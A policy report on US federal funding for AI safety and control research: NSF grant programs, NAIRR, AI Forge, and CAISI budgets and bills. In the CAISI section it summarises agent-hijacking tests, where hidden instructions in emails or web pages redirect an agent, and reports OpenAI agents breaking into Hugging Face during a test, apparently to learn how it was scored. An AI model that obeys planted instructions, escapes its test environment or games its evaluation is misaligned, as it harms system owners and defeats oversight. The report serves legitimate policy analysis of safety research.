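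On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the award, worth $35 million over five years. It will run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center's staff will build a single website for all of NAIRR's resources, coordinate the companies and agencies that provide them, train and support users, and take over suitable parts of the pilot.

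The center is a small version of the operating organization in the task force's plan. Its award averages $7 million a year, compared with the $55 million to $65 million the task force expected operations to cost. The award pays for coordination, so it adds no large new supply of chips. Researchers should find NAIRR easier to use, but the amount of computing they can share will still depend on yearly appropriations and what partners offer.

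The call came from the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure in NSF's computing directorate, so CRA's concern about reallocation applies to current programs as well as a future law. NSF has committed to NAIRR for five years while its core research budgets are shrinking, though $7 million a year is a modest part of the directorate's spending.

The award gives NAIRR some stability through 2031, but it does not make the program permanent in law. NSF normally needs new appropriations to pay for later years of such an award, and a future administration could decide not to continue it.

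### The regional hubs

NSF announced a larger program on August 4, 2026, which will spend $100 million on State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. In each hub, universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropies will pool their resources to build computing facilities. NSF will initially support up to ten hubs, with one award per state or region.

The hubs' partners are supposed to provide most of the computing, while NSF will pay for coordination, technical specialists who help researchers use the machines, faculty training and course development. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to support the hubs, though this doesn't guarantee that they will contribute. A state with a large technology industry or a wealthy donor will find it easier to build a hub than one with neither, so some of the unequal access that NAIRR was supposed to correct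 could remain.

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said the partners would unlock computing on a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. That claim is untested because Congress has not come close to funding the federal program its own task force designed. One advantage of the hubs over the task force's plan is that they can start without $433 million a year from Congress.

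NSF encourages the hubs to connect with NAIRR so that researchers could use the national service when a regional machine is full. NSF's announcement of the operations center describes a similar link and connections to two programs that make scientific data easier to use with AI.

The hubs are meant to support the Genesis Mission and the use of AI across the sciences. NSF's announcement does not mention AI safety as a purpose or reserve any computing for it. A safety researcher at a participating university could apply for time on a hub's machines, but would compete with chemists, biologists and engineers whose work matches the program's stated aims more closely.

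## National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research

NSF opened a grant program for AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in February 2023, five months before Bengio and Russell testified. It was to award $20 million over two years, about a quarter of it from private donors. A rough successor, run jointly with the Defense Department, had no active projects as of late August 2026. NSF probably spends between $6 million and $30 million a year on alignment and control research, counting these programs and a share of its ordinary computer science grants.

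### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

A learning-enabled system is any system with machine learning inside it, such as a chatbot, a self-driving car or a power grid that uses AI to balance supply and demand. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million in each of FY2023 and FY2024, if funds were available. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make up to five small awards and four large ones in each round, which would cost at most:

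(5 × $0.8 million) + (4 × $1.5 million) = $10 million

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. The call also lists Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, as a partner. Good Ventures pays for most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so its contribution is probably the same $5 million. If the planned $20 million included that gift, private donors covered a quarter of the program and NSF covered the other $15 million. Employees of the two donors could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

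Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their whole system and under what conditions it would hold. They also had to propose a way to measure the system's safety and then test it. For example, a team working on delivery drones might define safety as never flying within two meters of a person, claim that this holds in winds of up to 30 miles an hour, and check the claim in simulation and then in flight. NSF returned large proposals without review if they did not include experiments on a real system.

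The call ruled out projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also ruled out research on defending systems against attackers.

Alignment research clearly qualified. NSF wanted researchers to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". It also invited work on inspecting the internal logic of trained models to find behavior that outside testing would miss. But the call also covered hospitals, courts, finance and robots, and it reserved no money for alignment or control.

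### The first awards

On October 31, 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, slightly more money and projects than it had planned. The average award was about $990,000.

A Harvard project would develop mathematical methods to ensure that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT do not stray from their intended behavior. This is alignment and control research. A University of Virginia project would stress-test the software in self-driving cars by searching for rare but realistic traffic situations in which it fails, then improve the software to prevent those failures from recurring. This is valuable safety engineering, but it belongs in the broader trustworthy-AI category.

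Most of the other projects were closer to Virginia's than to Harvard's. They dealt with power systems, robots, autonomous vehicles and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Judging by NSF's summaries, only one other project was clearly about alignment. The University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois would check whether AI programs that generate their output step by step obey safety constraints. If that project and Harvard's each cost the average amount, about $2 million of the $10.9 million went to alignment and control research.

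More of the projects could be counted as AI safety research. Princeton researchers would build a supervisor that continuously watches a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. Some AI control researchers study a similar setup for language models, in which a trusted monitor checks the actions of a more capable model that may not be trustworthy. Methods for one could help with the other. Several projects also aim for mathematical guarantees. Russell prefers these to best efforts, so he might count more of the projects than a researcher who studies deception in chatbots would.

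### Where the program came from and how it ended

The July 2023 hearing cannot have led to the program, since the first application deadline had passed in May. According to the call, the program arose from the joint goals of NSF and its two philanthropic partners, and Congress is not known to have instructed NSF to create it. The National AI Initiative Act did not require such a program, and NSF could pay for its share from its general research account.

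Congress contributed to the program only indirectly, by funding NSF's general account. NSF officials and private donors chose AI safety as the subject. This arrangement also made the program easy to end, because NSF could stop inviting proposals without anyone's permission.

Applications for the second round were due on January 16, 2024. No announcement like the one for the first round has been found, so only $10.9 million of the planned $20 million is confirmed as awarded.

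Russell had wanted Congress to enlarge the program, but NSF did not renew it. Its rules set it to run from FY2023 to FY2024, and NSF has since archived the program's page. The three-year grants from the first round are now ending.

### Other programs with safety content

Three other NSF efforts have a partial claim to be funding AI safety.

NSF has funded National AI Research Institutes since FY2019, together with other agencies and companies. Each institute brings several universities together around one theme. The one that most obviously counts as AI safety research is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, led by the University of Maryland. NSF and NIST launched it in May 2023 with $20 million over five years. It studies how to involve the public in designing AI and how people decide whether to trust it. This work fits a broad definition of AI safety but has little to do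 with keeping a capable system under control.

Future institutes will likely focus less on safety, because NSF plans to direct its new FY2027 investments in the program toward AI for science and combining AI with quantum computing.

In 2024 NSF awarded $9 million to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service for experiments on the internals of large language models. Researchers send an experiment to a computer that already has the model loaded and get back data on the model's internal activity, which commercial chatbots don't show. This reduces small groups' need to find enough chips to run large models themselves.

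Of the three, this comes closest to the narrow definition, because many methods for detecting deception or hidden goals require access to a model's internals. Linguists and psychologists can use it too, so not every experiment will concern safety. It works only with models whose developers have released them.

**Secure and trustworthy computing.** NSF's main cybersecurity program, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, is much larger. NSF expects to spend $60 million a year on about 75 awards through it. "Cybersecurity and artificial intelligence" is one of the program's five topics. NSF does not say how it divides the money among them, but an equal share would be $12 million a year.

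The program fits the broad definition. Its subject is trust in the face of malicious intent, which includes cases where a criminal tricks a company's AI agent into leaking data. Researchers are supposed to submit reliability proposals elsewhere if they do not involve a malicious or deceptive threat. A researcher might argue that a deceptive model is such a threat, but reviewers could reasonably disagree.

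Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, by contrast, excluded research on attackers. Now that it has closed, none of these programs clearly covers a proposal about a model that develops the wrong goal with no attacker involved. Such a proposal would usually go to one of NSF's core computing programs, where it would compete with proposals on every other subject in the field.

A few safety projects have also received computing time through the NAIRR pilot, including one at Drexel University on making language models more transparent, according to Drexel Magazine's *Guardrails for AI Technology*.

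### Grants in 2025 and 2026

NSF made 8,377 new grants overall in FY2025, a decrease of 21 percent, according to the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE 2026). If safety proposals fared as well as the rest, NSF made about a fifth fewer safety grants than it otherwise would have.

In April 2025, NSF also began canceling existing grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants for research on misinformation and on diversity in science. More than 1,000 projects lost their funding within about a month. Some of the misinformation projects dealt with AI-generated text, images or video, which counts at most as trustworthy-AI research. NSF did not name alignment or control research as a target.

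Safety researchers could still lose money for reasons unrelated to AI. During disputes between the administration and two universities in 2025, NSF ended grants at Harvard and suspended about 300 at UCLA. The two universities held the first-round awards closest to alignment research, so the disputes put those awards at risk. Judges later ruled against both NSF actions.

NSF's reported spending on AI rose during the same period, to $965 million in its FY2025 plan, 52 percent more than in its FY2024 plan. That was about $90 million less than the $1,055 million that the National AI Initiative Act authorized for FY2025. Level funding would have left a gap of $420 million. The $655 million requested for FY2027 would be a 32 percent cut from FY2025, so the administration seems to be protecting AI less than a comparison with FY2024 suggests.

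Part of the increase may come from how NSF counts AI spending rather than from new research, since NSF warns that its AI figures can overlap with other topics. NSF's website gives another figure, "over $700 million each year".

The administration also wanted a different mix of AI research. According to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the FY2026 request would have cut AI spending in the computing directorate from $342 million to $285 million, while raising it from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in the main geosciences programs. Congress rejected the overall request, but under a budget like this, total AI spending could rise while the directorate most likely to fund safety research had less to spend on AI.

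Grants for AI safety research may soon become harder to track. An executive order of September 29, 2026, directs agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NSF's *Super Intelligence* applies it to all of the agency's AI research. Safety researchers use nearly the same word for AI that far exceeds human abilities, so a grant labeled "super intelligence research" could be about that kind of AI or about an unrelated use of AI, such as research on crop disease.

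### The AI Action Plan's research call

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which called for investment in AI interpretability, control and robustness. It recommended a program led by DARPA, the military research agency, working with CAISI and NSF. The plan mostly aimed to speed up AI development and adoption, but this recommendation overlapped considerably with what the academics had requested. The plan could not provide any money because it was a White House policy document.

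The plan's first visible effect at NSF was a change of wording. In its FY2026 budget request, the agency promised research on the "explainability and robustness" of AI decisions. In its FY2027 request, the first after the plan, it promised research on their "interpretability, control and robustness". The phrase appears, without a funding amount, in a long list that also includes computer vision, robotics and new hardware.

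The recommended program followed in June 2026, when NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge. Eight frontier AI companies and AI officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose 15 research challenges, which the agencies sorted into three areas:

- AI interpretability, which means making a system's behavior and decisions understandable to the people who operate it.
- AI control, which includes ways to show that today's models stay within limits, and groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems".
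- Adversarial robustness, or AI that keeps working properly when an enemy is trying to fool it.

The second area is very close to the problem that Bengio and Russell described to the Senate. The first area also contributes to alignment and control research, while the third mostly fits the broad definition. DARPA (2026) argues for public money much as the academics did, writing that companies leave these problems "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

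AI Forge has a different purpose, however, which is to make AI dependable enough for the military and intelligence agencies to adopt. An interpretability tool built for the military may also help find a hidden goal in a commercial model, but the government sponsors will choose projects for their value to national security.

#### How the grants work

DARPA first asked universities to describe what they could contribute, and received nearly 130 responses, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, collects short proposals. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the main conditions:

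- Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one of the 15 challenges.
- Awards last 12 months, with a limit of $1.5 million in the first cycle.
- The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project, and only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead one.
- The program handles computing and access to frontier models separately from that limit.
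- Teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source license.

AI Forge awards are large for their length. A $1.5 million Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant could last four years, which is $375,000 a year, while an AI Forge award can provide the full $1.5 million in one. The help with computing also addresses one of the main obstacles academics face. But a doctoral student needs funding for about five years, and a professor cannot easily build a research group on one-year awards. Because each university can submit only one proposal, a safety team at a large university may also have to compete with colleagues there before it can apply.

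#### Whether money followed

DARPA and NSF's AI Forge program followed about 11 months after the Action Plan's call, but the agencies have not announced a total budget or how they will divide the cost. Matthew Marge, DARPA's program manager, gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI*.

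By late August 2026, 129 institutions had joined and the first cycle had closed to applications, but GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, listed no active projects. New calls are supposed to come about every six months. If "several" means six $1.5 million awards a year, the program would spend $9 million a year before computing costs, slightly less than the $10 million a year planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

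AI Forge also has no known appropriation of its own. The NSF official who announced it heads the agency's technology directorate, TIP, whose budget has grown since FY2024. If TIP pays NSF's share, the program could expand without taking money from core computer science.

### An estimate of NSF's yearly spending

NSF does not publish a total for alignment and control research, so any figure depends on assumptions. The estimate below is for FY2026, with each multiyear grant divided evenly across its years.

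| Source of funding | Low | Assumption | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $0.5 million | Only the two clearest first-round projects count, over four years | $5.0 million | All of NSF's planned $15 million counts, over three years |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $1.8 million | $9 million over five years | $2.3 million | $9 million over four years |
| Secure and trustworthy computing | $0 | No projects count | $3.0 million | 5 percent of $60 million counts |
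| AI Forge | $0 | No awards before the year ended | $3.0 million | Six awards of $1.5 million; NSF pays half, and two-thirds of the work counts |
| Other computing grants | $3.4 million | 1 percent of the computing directorate's $342 million for AI | $17.1 million | 5 percent of the same amount |
| **Total** | **$5.7 million** | | **$30.4 million** | |

The range is therefore about $6 million to $30 million. The high figure is 0.35 percent of NSF's FY2026 budget, and the low one is less than 0.1 percent.

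The last row matters most but has the weakest support. NSF has funded ordinary grants on interpretability and on learning human preferences, so the true amount is above zero, but the 1 percent and 5 percent shares are guesses. The directorate's AI figure is from FY2024, and NSF has since cut its core programs. The high estimate may count some grants twice, because the AI total probably includes parts of the other programs in the table. Someone could narrow the range considerably by classifying each grant from its abstract in NSF's public award database.

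The estimate also depends on how broadly AI safety is defined. Trustworthy-AI research at the Maryland institute ($4 million a year) and in the cybersecurity program ($12 million a year, if its AI topic gets an equal share of the funding) comes to $16 million a year, although the high estimate already includes up to $3 million of that. A full count under the broad definition would also include fairness, privacy and reliability projects from across the agency.

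### Philanthropic funding

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a private funder, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and said it expected to award about $40 million over five months. That is twice the planned two-year budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and more than the high estimate of NSF's annual spending on alignment and control.

The two amounts measure somewhat different things. The $40 million was what one donor planned to spend on a single call for proposals, not what it had paid out, and it leaves out every other donor. The call was also open to nonprofits and to researchers outside the United States, while NSF's figure mostly covers American universities. Adding private and federal totals would also count some money twice, since Open Philanthropy's earlier $5 million reached researchers through NSF.

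Schmidt Sciences is another donor. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission behind the $32 billion target, founded it with his wife, Wendy. It is supporting academic and nonprofit researchers in a competition to detect deception by language models. Some teams will create models with hidden deceptive behavior, and others will try to find that behavior without knowing what it is. The competition directly tests whether interpretability tools work, and it fits the narrow definition better than most of the projects in NSF's first round.

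Donors can also move faster than NSF and fund a subject before it has support in Washington, as Open Philanthropy did when it helped pay for NSF's program in 2023. But their priorities can change without any public process, and a few wealthy people decide what most of the field works on. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that private donors paid for most safety research outside the AI companies, and this is probably still true.

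## The federal AI testing center and its budget

Congress also funds work on AI risks at NIST through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and helps write voluntary standards. Congress allowed the center up to $10 million for FY2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and the same amount for FY2026. No law establishes the center, but the House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would.

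### Why testing counts as safety research

As Amodei argued when he asked Congress to fund NIST, a testing requirement protects people only if the tests find the dangerous behavior.

In January 2025, the institute's staff published an experiment on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The strongest attack in an existing public test succeeded 11 percent of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The staff then wrote new attacks aimed at that model, and the best succeeded 81 percent of the time. Under a rule banning agents that could be hijacked in more than a fifth of attempts, this agent would have passed the old test but failed the new one.

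Rare failures are also hard to measure. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks will probably miss it:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The test therefore has a 90 percent chance of finding no dangerous failures, yet a company that runs the agent on a million tasks a day should expect about 100 of them daily. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure.

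A capable model may also work out how testers will grade it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST will grade models with exclusive data. This helps because a model that saw the test questions during training can score well from memory.

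CAISI does less alignment and control research, such as testing for deception or resistance to human control, than testing for hijacking, data leaks or help with weapons. Those latter tests mostly belong to the broader trustworthy-AI category.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after the President signed his executive order on AI. The Commerce Department did not need a new law to create it, because NIST already had statutory authority to work on AI measurement and standards. But a Commerce Secretary can reorganize or close an office that no law requires.

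In June 2025 Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, dropping "safety" from its title. Its mission statement also changed, according to MeriTalk. The center now concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on comparing American models with foreign ones. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found easier to hijack than the American models it tested.

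Much of the earlier work continued under the new name. The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let its staff test models before release. These agreements are voluntary, so the center cannot require a company to submit a model or stop its release.

Universities take part mainly through a consortium that NIST started in February 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations. Members contribute expertise, but membership does not come with a research grant. NIST sometimes funds universities directly. In September 2024, it awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a center on AI measurement. That award came from NIST and is not part of the institute's own budget.

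### What Congress assigned and what NIST controls

| Fiscal year | Amount Congress assigned to the center | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement |
| 2025 | No new amount | Full-year continuing resolution |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement |
| 2027 | Pending | Continuing resolution through December 11 |

The FY2026 wording gives NIST a lot of discretion over CAISI's funding. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the explanatory statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI $6 million and still follow the statement, as long as it spent at least $55 million on AI research and measurement overall.

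In an April 2026 letter, House members counted the $10 million as part of the $55 million. By that count, at least $45 million went to NIST's other AI work. Some of that money may help CAISI, since NIST's laboratories also develop tests and standards, but Congress did not assign it to the center. The full $10 million is about half a percent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget.

NIST can also support the center by lending it staff or moving money from other programs. The CJS bill has long required agencies to notify the Appropriations Committees before moving larger sums. No total is known for this support in any year, including FY2025, when Congress set no new amount, so the center may have spent more or less than $10 million in a given year.

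NIST's research account grew by $392 million in FY2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, but the growth did little for CAISI. Most of it seems to have gone to local community projects that individual members of Congress requested.

For FY2027, the House bill would give NIST's research programs $725 million outside those projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. That is a cut of $119 million, or about 14 percent. If NIST spread the cut evenly, the center's maximum would fall to about $8.6 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists AI among the fields it wants NIST to support. Neither chamber's FY2027 figure for the center is confirmed. In the meantime, the center can keep operating at about its FY2026 rate.

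### The 2024 bills

Members of both chambers tried to write the institute into law in 2024. In the Senate, the Future of AI Innovation Act would have made it permanent and directed it to develop tests and voluntary standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024.

The House version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have authorized $10 million for FY2025 and renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety". The House Science Committee approved it on September 11, 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*). Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

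Both approaches reappeared in later bills. Section 101 of S. 3952, a Senate bill, would put CAISI into law (U.S. Congress, 2026). In the House, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, reused much of the other approach in his *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

Lieu's bill would authorize $10 million for FY2027 and no specific amount for later years, but it has the clearest instruction on research. The center would have to "support research that assesses and mitigates" risks from AI, including safety risks, over several timescales. It would also have to coordinate with NSF and set up a consortium that includes academics. The bill does not specify whether the center should support research through grants, contracts or its own staff. No committee is known to have voted on it.

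### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Its provisions on CAISI draw on the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

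The draft has four titles:

- **Frontier AI.** Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Private auditors would check their compliance, and federal law would override many state laws on AI development.
- **Workforce.** The government would support AI education and collect better data on how AI affects jobs.
- **Cybersecurity.** The draft would renew an expiring cybersecurity law and help people who maintain important open-source software.
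- **Research.** Agencies would organize testbeds, public data and prize-style "grand challenges", and the draft would establish NAIRR.

The draft's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model "evading control" of its developer or user, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Bengio and Russell described this danger to the Senate. The draft deals with it mostly through company plans, audits and incident reports, and its table of contents lists no grant program for research on it.

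CAISI would become a partial regulator. It would license the auditors, review their findings and refer violations to the Attorney General, who could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days.

The draft would authorize $100 million a year for FY2027 through FY2029, ten times the center's current maximum. The center would have 27 duties. One is to research the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and this work could include alignment and control. Others are to examine computer supply chains, study how AI could help detect fraud, and keep a list of occupations that need training. If the center divided the full amount equally, each duty would get $3.7 million a year.

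The center could also charge the auditors and large developers for the cost of its work and spend the fees on any of its duties, including research, without a new appropriation. This would be unusually valuable for safety research, because the center would have income even if Congress appropriated nothing. But the section on CAISI and the center's authority to charge fees would both expire three years after enactment.

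Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Cybersecurity Dive found Democrats who objected to the limits on state laws and Republicans who worried that regulation would hold back innovation. Some in the industry called the audits too aggressive, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. No committee is known to have voted on the full draft, but its sponsors have introduced parts of it separately.

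### The bill the House Science Committee approved

One of those parts is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9363. Obernolte introduced it on June 18 with cosponsors including Babin, a Republican leader on the issue, and Foushee, a Democratic leader on it. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25, the same day it approved the CREATE AI Act.

The version the committee considered, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its main duties would be to:

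- test American and foreign AI systems for security flaws and national security risks
- sign voluntary testing agreements with developers
- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, including standards for interpretability
- compare AI progress in the United States with progress in rival countries
- run a program of "measurement research" on what AI systems can and cannot do

The bill gives the center no power to regulate, and the word "safety" does not appear in the substitute. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032, $120 million in total, but the center's legal basis would end five years after enactment. If the bill became law this month, the legal basis would end only about two months into FY2032.

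Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities, Roll Call reported. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the amount in his earlier draft, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew the right number. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, had already said that the center should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). He wanted to settle the amount later to avoid endangering the bill.

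Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially hired technical experts. The center could pay these experts up to the Vice President's salary, which is high for a government job but low for a leading AI researcher.

The committee did expand the center's research. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists three successful amendments:

- Foushee added research on explainability and interpretability.
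- Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for AI agents.
- George Whitesides, a California Democrat, told the center to study trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

Foushee's amendment comes closest to what the academics requested, but it came with no extra money. The bill has had no known floor vote.

| | American Leadership in AI Act | Great American AI Act draft | H.R. 9363 |
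|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized for the center | $10 million for FY2027 | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | $20 million a year for six years |
| Research | Must support research on safety and other risks | Studies and research on advanced AI | Measurement and interpretability research |
| Dedicated grant program at the center | No | No | No |
| Regulatory role | None | Licenses auditors and refers violations | None |
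| Expires after enactment | Six years | Three years | Five years |
| Status | No known committee vote | Discussion draft | Approved by committee, 29–0 |

### After the summer incidents

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the larger Great American AI Act framework.

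The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing auditors and setting minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. The earlier draft gave the licensing to CAISI. Separating licensing from testing could help the center, since companies may share more with a tester that cannot punish them, but it could also weaken the center's claim to any new funding.

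The Hugging Face break-in increased the pressure on Congress. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in early August, lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" approach while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containment, which means keeping an AI system from reaching computers outside its test. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also pressed for a committee vote in September.

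As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the bill went to committee. That month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). No safeguards bill is known to have passed since.

Congress passed the September continuing resolution. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the resolution also extended an expiring cybersecurity law until December 11. Lawmakers can therefore attach technology policy to a spending bill when they agree on it. No similar provision to expand CAISI's budget is known.

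### Whether the center should fund outside research

House committee members disagreed about the center's budget but hardly discussed whether some of it should go to outside researchers. Lieu's bill, however, would require the center to support research that reduces risks, while H.R. 9363 is mostly about testing, standards and comparisons with rivals.

The best argument for funding outside research is that the center needs tests that don't exist yet. Nobody can reliably tell whether a model is hiding a goal, and 15 specially hired experts are unlikely to solve that problem alone. Unlike NSF, the center has agreements to test unreleased models, so it could help academics run experiments on them under suitable security rules.

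Outside researchers could also make more of the results public. H.R. 9363 would let the center keep its evaluations private and bar it from publishing a company's information without the company's consent. University researchers usually want to publish, though they would still have to protect confidential information.

The case against outside grants is mainly about money and speed. NSF's first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants cost $10.9 million, more than CAISI's maximum budget for FY2026. A three-year grant is also too slow for urgent questions about a model that a company plans to release next month. NSF already has staff who run grant competitions, so a second program at NIST could duplicate their work.

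The center could also have a conflict of interest. If it paid for a new safety method and then judged companies by whether they used that method, it would have a reason to overrate it. Companies might also share less with the center if they expected it to pass their information to university researchers.

The case for concentrating on tests is stronger at $10 million a year, because a few large grants would use up the budget. At $100 million, the center could afford both tests and outside research. Reserving a fifth of that budget for outside research would provide $20 million a year, which is within the estimated $6 million to $30 million that NSF spends on alignment and control research.

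### Whose request the center meets

CAISI comes closest to meeting the request from Amodei and Anthropic. Its $10 million for FY2024 was two-thirds of the $15 million increase that Anthropic had proposed, although Congress took it from NIST's existing research account and did not guarantee the full amount. CAISI is also a good match for Bourgon's request for tests of dangerous capabilities.

The center meets less of what the academics wanted. CAISI mainly measures risks, which was only part of Tegmark's request. Russell wanted AI that is safe by design, while CAISI mostly examines systems that companies have already built. The laboratories Bengio proposed would have developed their own safety methods and frontier models, which the center has neither the money nor the mandate to do.

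H.R. 9363 would narrow the gap slightly through Foushee's interpretability amendment. If Congress appropriated the full $20 million and the center spent a quarter of it on interpretability research at universities, the universities would receive $5 million a year, about half of what NSF planned to award annually through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

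## Explanations for the gap between requests and funding

Congress has held no known vote on a grant program for alignment and control research. No debate or roll call shows why Congress never funded one, so any explanation is an inference. The most useful check is to see which other AI programs received money in the same years.

### AI programs that Congress did fund

| Program | Amount | How Congress provided it | Purpose |
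|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Up to $10 million for FY2024 and again for FY2026 | Explanatory statements | Testing AI models |
| NAIRR pilot | $30 million for FY2026 | Yearly appropriation | Computing for researchers |
| Energy Department data program | $150 million in July 2025 | Reconciliation law | Preparing scientific data for AI |
| NNSA program | $115 million in July 2025 | Reconciliation law | AI for national security missions |

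The last two items come from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act and are listed in the House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The Act passed through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, outside the yearly appropriations bills. Together the two items total $265 million, about 13 times what NSF planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems over two years.

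The letters that members of Congress send to appropriators each year, requesting money for particular programs, may offer better evidence. No known letter requests $50 million for AI control research. If a member did request it and the subcommittee chair left it out, congressional priorities caused the gap. If no member did, the idea never reached the people who write the bill.

### Witnesses spoke to the wrong committees

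Bengio and Russell made their requests to a Judiciary subcommittee, which does not write NSF's budget. Two subcommittee members, Chris Coons and John Kennedy, also sat on the Appropriations Committee, but neither is among the five senators listed as present in the Senate Judiciary Committee record.

Still, the witnesses' requests reached people with power over spending. Martin Heinrich, who helped organize the Insight Forums and write the Senate roadmap, was an appropriator at the time, yet the roadmap reserved no money for alignment or control research. Other witnesses testified before the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over NSF, but the NAIRR bill they supported still has not become law. A better choice of committee would have helped, but probably not enough to change the outcome.

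### Requests named no sum, agency or bill

An appropriator who wanted to act on Bengio's testimony would have had to decide what the program was, where to put it and how much it should cost. Anthropic had already made those decisions in its memo, which requested a $15 million increase for NIST, and Congress then allowed the new institute at NIST up to $10 million. The memo may not have caused the appropriation, since the Biden administration had created the institute and had its own reasons to want it funded.

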